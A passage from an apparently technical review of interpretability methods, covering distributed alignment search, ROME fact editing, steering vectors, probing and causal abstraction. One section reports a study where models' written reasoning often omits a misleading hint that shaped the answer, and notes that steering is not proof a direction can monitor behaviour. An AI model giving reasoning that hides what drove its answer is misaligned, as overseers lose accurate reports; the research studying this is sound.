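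Two real signals could still be cancelling at such a place, as Wu and colleagues suggested for their toy network. Even then, only their net effect reaches the output, and the upper end of its confidence interval had a median of 0.1% of the total effect. This measurement doesn't settle whether the hidden signal should be called an illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the loss target inside the model as well. When they trained DAS with squared error to match the total effect, its effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. When they trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching at each place, its effect ended close to that target.

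Untrained directions provide better evidence. Across all tasks except the indirect object ones, patching along the difference between average activations produced 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two produced 2.11 times. So even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Whether it does depends on the direction, and training with cross-entropy favours directions that do.

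### Matching the output instead of maximising it

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already argued that objectives which maximise a probability make interventions prone to overfitting. In *Faithful Bi-directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, they kept the patching step of DAS but replaced its loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those the model gives when it reads the source input normally. This divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only when they are identical. The loss therefore goes up if a patch makes the model more certain of the answer than the source input does.

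This worked fairly well at the final state, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times. The loss compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the direction that best matches all of them can overshoot or undershoot on the two answers the task is about.

The new loss helped much less inside the model. Whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect at 4,630 places. Directions trained with the new loss still had a clear effect of their own at 3,720 of these, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy and 4,354 for the squared error aimed at the total effect. This is because the loss still targets the model's complete output on the other input, so it rewards a direction for producing that output even from a place that contributes nothing to it. These experiments tested patching,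 so they do not measure how well the method steers a model, which is what Bao and colleagues designed it for.

### The CausalGym ranking

The excess changes how we should read some published comparisons. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ranked seven methods of finding directions on 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the model has to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". To score a method, they patched its direction and measured the average change in log odds, then took the highest value across parts of the sentence in each layer and averaged these values over layers. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95. A linear probe, a classifier trained to read the concept from the activation, came second with 3.42.

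Arora and colleagues also scored whole-state patching, which they called a much more expressive intervention than any of the methods they ranked. In the smallest Pythia model, however, it averaged 1.40, while DAS averaged 3.94. One task requires this model to choose between "ever" and "never", and it is right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching scored 0.10 on this task and DAS scored 5.50, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the other answer by about 245. The DAS score seems unlikely to describe a mechanism for the task, because the model cannot do it.

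Arora and colleagues repeated the tasks with the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give" in place of the real ones, then subtracted each method's score on this control from its score on the real task. In Pythia-6.9B, this reversed the methods' order, with DAS at 2.48 and the probe at 3.79. They concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by the score of whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, and typically two to three times as high. The other methods scored higher in only 112 of 1,740 cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code that swapped the token positions of the two sentences and affected 19 of the tasks. When they corrected it for five of the smaller models, the score for the difference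 between average activations rose from about 0.6–0.8 of the whole-state score to nearly equal to it. The probes did just as well, and DAS still scored far higher than both.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS outperforms whole-state patching because it finds better places in the model. They rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and looked at the places where DAS did best. Whole-state patching did about as well there as at its own best places, so nearly all of DAS's lead was excess over whole-state patching at the same places.

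The maps held up better than the ranking. Arora and colleagues used Pythia-1B to trace how a negation such as "No" at the start of a sentence affects a choice between "any" and "some" at the end. They described the negation's effect as moving to the word "that", then to an auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also produced more than the total effect at the first word of the sentence, while whole-state patching there produced at most 6% of it. A researcher using only DAS would conclude that the model still relies on that word.

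### The sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a single direction that carries the sentiment of a text. The study used movie reviews built from a template and measured the share of the logit difference between positive and negative reviews that a patch restores. In Pythia-1.4B, DAS restored 109.8% at its best layer, compared with 71.1% for logistic regression and 73.9% for the difference between average activations. The study's code patches the direction at every position of a layer. Copying every activation in a layer restores exactly 100%, so patching the DAS direction alone had a larger effect than copying the whole layer.

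The results do not clearly show that one direction does better than the whole layer, although it first appeared to. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the same code from three starting points, they got 114.7%, where 100% would match the whole layer, with a confidence interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval included 100% in six of the seven models they tried and lay below it in the seventh. The intervals have to be wide because there were only 22 to 28 test prompts per model and the published score is the best of many layers. Pythia-410M, which scored 198.8%, is a borderline case because its interval includes 100% only after a correction for the small number of prompts.

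This is also not a clear example of an objective creating an excess. Tigges and colleagues used the average logit difference as their loss, which rewards a larger effect without limit. But their code trains the direction by patching it only at the adjective, so training never directly rewarded the effect they reported.

The direction may still capture sentiment. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the cosine similarity between any two of them was at least 0.73, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Four of the methods do not optimise the output, so their agreement with DAS is better evidence that the direction captures sentiment than a score above 100% is.

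### Why accuracy can hide the excess

Interchange accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, not on the margin. If patching the whole state already produces the expected answer on every pair, a direction with three times the effect gets the same accuracy. Benchmarks such as RAVEL and *MIB* (2025) mostly rank methods by interchange accuracy.

The excess does appear in accuracy when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had already reported linear mappings with a higher interchange accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that the mapping may partly learn the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases at the final state where DAS exceeded the total effect. In another 317, both were perfectly accurate, so an excess could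 not appear in accuracy. Inside the model, the excess appeared in accuracy at 8,800 of the 16,489 places.

Switching from the logit difference to accuracy therefore only makes the excess harder to see, because the patched output still moves too far.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should also do the following:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and give a confidence interval.
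2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the learned direction has a clear effect but whole-state patching does not, do not take the result as evidence that the model uses that place.

In every case, the researcher should also repeat the patch while holding attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and works for directions found by any method.

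The reference has to come from the same layer and tokens as the learned direction, because even copying entire activations can restore more than 100% of the logit difference. In Pythia-410M, copying the entire activations of just the adjective and the verb in a movie review restored 121.7% at one layer. This is possible because a run that mixes two inputs can move the output further than either input would. A learned direction could therefore score 115% there and still have less effect than copying the entire activations.

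The reference could also be too low. It comes from patching the whole state at only the last token of each part of a sentence, together with at most one other part. If the model uses a place only in combination with two or more other parts, this patching will miss it, and some of the apparent excess could be the model's own effect. Few places changed status when a second part was added, which is reassuring, but the experiment did not try patching three parts together.

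The theory is accurate at the final state in thirteen of the fourteen models. The exception is Gemma-2-9B, which squashes its final scores into a fixed range, and most of the discrepancy disappears without that step. But inside the models, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly by changing attention, so the formula gives only a rough idea of where the excess will be large. The comparison with whole-state patching uses measured effects, so it does not depend on the theory.

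All the models were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. At the final state, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested subspaces of up to 64 dimensions, and the excess persisted. Inside the models, they trained only single directions, and they mapped the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on just three grammar tasks. The same numbers may not hold for current assistants.

An excess does not by itself show that a direction is wrong, because a direction can carry the right concept and still push the output too far. The layer 8 direction in GPT-2 small fails the third step, as hoped, but the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has an excess. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the whole residual vector reduced it by 123.6%.

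A ratio of 1 also does not show that a direction is right. In the toy network with three neurons, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching, so this direction would pass the check even though it works through the dormant neuron.

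## Does a successful edit or steering vector show where a behaviour is computed?

Researchers patch activations to learn how a model works, but they also change models for practical reasons, such as correcting a fact or altering a tone. A successful change does not necessarily show where the model stores the fact or produces the behaviour.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

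1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one of the stored activations back.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual vector at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model processes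 the subject's last token.

To test this, they rewrote facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats an MLP layer's output matrix, W_out, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. Suppose we want the model to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key *k* is the activation of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random preceding texts. The value *z* is the output that the layer would have to produce there for the model to answer "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". It then edits the matrix:

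W_out′ = W_out + a bᵀ, where b = C⁻¹k and a = (z − W_out k) / (b·k)

*C* records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the edit's interference with other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *z*. For any other activation *x*, the edit adds (b·x)a to the layer's output, so *b* determines how much of *a* is added. The added matrix has rank one because every column is a multiple of *a*.

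On 7,500 false facts, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, among the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But ROME optimises *z* against the model's output, as DAS does with a direction, so an edit could succeed whatever the layer normally does.

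### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Tracing effects and edit success could both peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing said nothing about where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score, the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves:

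(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

They measured the tracing effect by restoring a window of five neighbouring MLP layers and recording how much of the right answer's probability came back. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, their correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

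These numbers partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the variance between layers probably comes from the last one. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, for which success was less uniform. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing's contribution was clearest in a task designed to resemble it, where fine-tuning had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

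Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing estimates where the model's activations carry a fact, while an edit shows where a change can override it. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer could outweigh what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. That would explain why edits work in so many layers, but it also means that a successful edit can't confirm that the edited layer already stored the fact.

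Tracing may still be informative about the model, and it helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit. Someone who only wants to edit a model can reasonably skip tracing, as *CounterMoral* (2026) does when it uses ROME at a default layer to change a model's moral judgements.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues explain these results by comparing ROME with an intervention on a single direction. The intervention replaces an MLP activation *x* with x − (v·x)v, where *v* can have any length. This changes the layer's output by −(v·x)W_out v, which has the same form as ROME's change, (b·x)a.

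To imitate a given ROME edit, *v* must meet two conditions. W_out v must point along *a*, so that the intervention writes in the right direction, and v·x must follow b·x with the sign reversed, so that the intervention responds to the right subject. The first condition fixes the row-space part of *v* up to scale. The null-space part doesn't affect what the intervention writes, so it can be chosen to help meet the second condition.

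Makelov and colleagues calculated such a direction for each of a set of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions had similar rewrite scores and changed the layer's output by similar amounts overall, and *v* was close to parallel with *b*. Removing the null-space part of *v* reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. The edit therefore works much like the dormant pathway in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It responds to the subject mainly through variation that W_out normally discards, and makes the layer write something it otherwise would not.

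This result shows that an edit *can* succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which is enough to explain what Hase and colleagues found. It does not show that layers 20 to 35 lack the facts. The output that the edit has to write determines the row-space part, so recognising the subject is largely left to the null-space part, and this could be true even in a layer that does store the fact. Makelov and colleagues see nothing wrong with an edit that activates a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model. They consider it an illusion to infer from the edit's success that the layer stores the fact.

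They found the same pattern with patches. For pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they used DAS to train a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the row-space part of the direction. Copying the layer's whole activation also had a negligible effect. Each patch has a matching rank-one edit to the layer's weights that changes its output at the patched token in the same way. The edit applies to every token, but the model's predictions were almost the same with the edit as with the patch.

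Wu and colleagues object to training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction fits the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer, and many directions could probably fit it equally well. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others.

This is a good reason not to conclude that the direction represents a landmark's location, but Makelov and colleagues do not claim it does. ROME also optimises its value for one fact at a time, so patches trained on one pair are a fair comparison for its edits. They are much weaker evidence about what DAS would find if trained on many facts.

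### Two ways to build a steering vector

A steering vector changes behaviour without changing any weights. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a vector *v* to the residual stream at one layer:

h → h + αv

The researcher sets the size of the shift through the number α, so a dormant direction can steer a model on its own, without a disconnected direction to activate it.

The simplest steering vector is a difference of means, the average activation on text that shows the behaviour minus the average on text that doesn't. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that this is the single shift that maps the second group of activations onto the first with the least squared error. The calculation doesn't use the model's output. The alternative is to train the vector by gradient descent until the steered model gives a high probability to some target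 text. This optimises the vector's effect on the output, whether or not activations normally vary along the vector. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), gradient-based methods can give strong control but are more complex to train and less interpretable.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared steering vectors computed from differences of means with vectors trained by gradient descent. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. For Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, they built vectors in four ways, two of each kind. On a test of general knowledge, all four raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to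 28 percentage points. Yet the difference-of-means vectors were nearly perpendicular to the gradient-trained ones, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.04. If the model normally uses a single direction for this behaviour, at least one kind of vector must be a poor guide to it.

### Different vectors, similar behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a simple reason to expect many vectors to work equally well. Adding a small shift α*v* to an activation changes the model's output scores by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* contains the rates at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If *Jn* = 0, then *v* plus any multiple of *n* has the same effect as *v*. Directions with exactly no effect may be rare in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 of GPT-2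 small that all later components ignore. But directions with a small effect are enough to make different vectors hard to tell apart by their results.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the argument. They steered two models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and scored the outputs with classifiers. Steering vectors computed from differences of means and from principal components (directions along which activations vary most) had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, but the scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that barely changed the trait would also produce similar scores.

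In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved Qwen's next-token scores 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as steering did. The perpendicular vector therefore affected the output, even if the classifiers hardly detected the change. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from directions along which activations hardly vary. These directions may be dormant rather than disconnected from the output, in which case steering along them could change it substantially.

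Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built steering vectors from differences of means for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, using seven prompt formats for each behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly steered better than the others. The choice of examples is unlikely to explain these differences, because vectors built from different samples of a few hundred examples in the same format had a similarity above 0.99.

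All seven formats moved the model in the intended direction on average, but on about a third of individual prompts it moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that this separation predicts how well steering works. So the geometry of ordinary activations helps predict whether a difference of means will work, even though it doesn't single out one vector.

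In Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues' steering vectors transferred well between kinds of hint and between sets of questions. The size of the effect depended mainly on where they tested a vector and much less on where they had built it. But steering worked reliably only in this model, the largest of the three they tried, and had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B.

Vectors that point in different directions may still act through the same later parts of the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced vectors built by several methods to a shared circuit, where they act partly by changing what attention heads write to the residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning and found that, near the last layer, a vector added after the attention step worked as well as one added before it. That vector either bypasses attention or acts through many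 heads together. A shared circuit is evidence about how steering takes effect, but the model may use a different circuit when it isn't steered.

### Does the model compute from the new value?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test this more directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one written state, without changing the visible text. If the model computes from this representation, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

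It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits to random directions. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer.

They then tried steering on the same task, with a vector built from the average output of selected attention heads. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit under the same rules. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. So the two interventions made quite different changes at that layer, even though their success rates were fairly similar. Later layers might still convert one change into the other.

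Shih and colleagues also steered two ordinary models on language tasks. The prompts contained examples with scrambled answers, and steering had to restore the correct pattern. For comparison, they took the final token's activations from a prompt with correct examples and copied them in at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each effect as a fraction of this repeated patch's effect.

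| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change at that layer. They worked, but copying in the activation the model has when it does the task normally had almost no effect at this layer alone, so the vectors did not work by restoring that activation. In Qwen, three comparison vectors of the same length, one of them built for a different task, worked at least as well, so the effect was not specific to this steering vector. In Llama, no comparison vector worked nearly as well.

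These results cover one task and one layer in each model. The researchers chose that layer because steering worked well there. They also intervened only at the last token, so they could have missed a representation of the task at other tokens or one that builds up over several layers.

### When control is enough

Like a successful patch, a successful edit or steering vector shows that the intervention can control a behaviour. To claim that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, researchers need separate evidence, such as a test of whether later steps compute from the altered value.

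Many people who edit or steer a model only need to control its behaviour, so it doesn't matter to them whether the intervention uses a dormant pathway. Someone who corrects an outdated fact needs to know that the model still gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased, that related facts change with it and that unrelated ones don't. Someone who steers a model's tone needs to know how often the vector has the opposite effect and whether it damages other abilities. Both can find this out by testing outputs on a wide range of prompts.

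Successfully steering a behaviour with a direction doesn't show that the direction can also be used to monitor it. For monitoring, the projection of the model's activations onto the direction must vary with the behaviour when nobody is steering. Similarly, a successful edit doesn't show that a fact is gone from the model, because an edit that overrides the fact in one layer may leave it intact in others.

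It is sometimes unclear whether a user needs to change a model's behaviour or explain it. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on general-knowledge questions that included a hint, the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among answers that matched the hint, the share that failed to mention it fell from 31% to 5%. This is a success if the goal is to make the model disclose hints. But the model chose the hinted answer only about a third of the time, so it often mentioned a hint that may have played no part in its answer. Making the model mention the hint is therefore not enough to explain why it answered as it did.

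## Can probes and flexible mappings find structure that a model does not use?

Probing reads a model's activations without changing the model, whereas editing and steering change the model and measure the effect on its output. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with a property of its input, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes w·h + b from the activation *h* and predicts that the input has the property if the result is above zero, so training it means choosing a direction *w* and a threshold. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

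The model may not use the information that a probe finds. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, for example, a probe could read the input perfectly from the disconnected neuron. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself and need little information from the model.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In one of their real tasks, a probe labelled every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the matching control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

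A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second fit random labels almost as well as real ones. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

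However, selectivity depends on what the activations encode as well as on the probe, because a probe must recognise a word from its activation before it can recall the word's random label. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random labels. That score made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike language because they give each word a fixed label, so a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always a verb.

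Researchers still use control tasks and adapt the labels to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make a patch succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments still scored higher on the real labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

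### Removing what a probe finds

Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's last-layer activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

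| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. Deleting information about parts of speech greatly reduced that accuracy, but deleting information about where phrases start did not, even though a probe could find it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in BERT's accuracy (0.085), though six is too few to establish much. The last row is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted nearly the whole representation space, and random deletion reduced accuracy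 almost as much.

In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both falls are slightly larger than those from deleting random directions, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers but not in the last. The method deletes only information that a linear probe can find.

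### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared two versions of one model that carry the same information but seem to use it differently. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a critical and an abstract description of each. They gave these descriptions to Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and measured each version's judgment of the action as its logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No".

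| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or critical framing | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Average judgment, sympathetic minus critical | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Largest cosine between framing and judgment directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The framing direction is the difference between the average activations for the two framings. The judgment direction is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No", which the model uses in its last step to score those answers. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model represents framing both before and after instruction tuning, and that tuning changed how the model reads out this representation.

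The change in behaviour supports this well. In the pretrained model, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of framing runs only from −0.09 to 0.16. The cosines are weaker evidence, because the framing direction in the instruction-tuned model is also nearly perpendicular to the judgment direction up to layer 22. Yet when the researchers copied the layer 20 activation from the critical version into the sympathetic one, they restored 89% of the difference in judgment, and the reverse patch restored 52%. Removing four framing directions at layer 20, after making them perpendicular to the judgment direction, shrank the effect of framing by 82%, compared with at most 23% for random directions. Later layers can evidently turn a signal that would not affect the last step into one that does.

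*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) also separates moral framing from judgment. Steering models along a direction for rule-based or consequence-based framing strongly shifted their answers. This is evidence that the direction can control the answers, but not that the models normally use it.

"Unused" here refers only to the yes-or-no verdict. The pretrained Gemma may use framing for other purposes, since pretrained models learn to continue text and the tone of a passage surely helps with that. The before-and-after comparison in *Decoded but Unused* covers only this one model, although framing shifted the judgments of all ten instruction-tuned models tested, from three families.

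### Causal abstraction

Since probes can't show what a model uses, many researchers prefer interventions. Interchange accuracy, the usual measure for DAS, rests on a theory called causal abstraction. It concerns a simple algorithm with named variables, a network, and a mapping that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under matched interventions:

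translation of (network's state after intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four bits. The algorithm checks whether the first two bits are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers yes if the two results agree. The network has two hidden units for the first pair, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the bits are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The mapping therefore translates "these two units are equal" as "the first pair is equal".

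On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the algorithm answers no, because only the first pair is equal. Replacing the values of the two hidden units with those from an input that begins (1, 0) changes "the first pair is equal" from true to false. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the algorithm answers yes, and the network has to answer yes too.

The choice of mapping matters a great deal. Suppose another system stores whether the first pair is equal and computes the final answer directly from all four bits, without comparing the second pair separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that a mapping can still translate this system into the original algorithm. The second pair is equal exactly when the final answer matches the stored result for the first pair, so the mapping can make the comparison that no separate part of the system makes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes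 the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

### How any network can match any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues worked out what happens when the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. DAS allows only rotations of a layer's activations, but they allowed any reversible function. They proved that some mapping then gives perfect interchange accuracy between *any* algorithm for a task and *any* network, under five assumptions:

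- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough, and deep enough, for its neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak assumptions for a language model. The second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

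Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough mapping can recover the inputs from the activations, calculate the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and select an activation that makes the network output that answer. This requires only that each input has a distinct activation and that some activation leads to each output.

The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could learn such a mapping from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some mappings using reversible neural networks. They began with small networks that classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, the task that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS. In trained networks, linear mappings matched the equality algorithms much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones. With non-linear mappings this difference disappeared, and so did the apparent evidence about where the network keeps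 the variables. The most complex mapping reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear mapping at the middle layer, interchange accuracy was close to 100% in untrained models of every size, none of which can do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect accuracy both before and throughout training. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training.

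An interchange accuracy near 100% is not strong evidence that a model implements the algorithm if an untrained model scores just as well. More generally, if every network matches every algorithm under some mapping, a match does not distinguish one network from another. In practice, a mapping of limited size can still fail to produce a match. For an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mappings were too small for this algorithm.

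### Restricting the mapping

The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings. This assumes that the model represents each variable in a linear subspace, and a linear mapping will miss any variable that it doesn't. The Pythia results give this restriction some support, because linear mappings succeeded roughly in line with the model's own performance on the task. But the restriction does not remove every problem, since the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from purely linear directions.

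*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map can't amplify a concept's weak signal into a strong one. This amounts to assuming that the concepts a model uses are prominent in its activations. Dormant pathways are a reason for this limit, but a model might also use a weak signal that later layers amplify.

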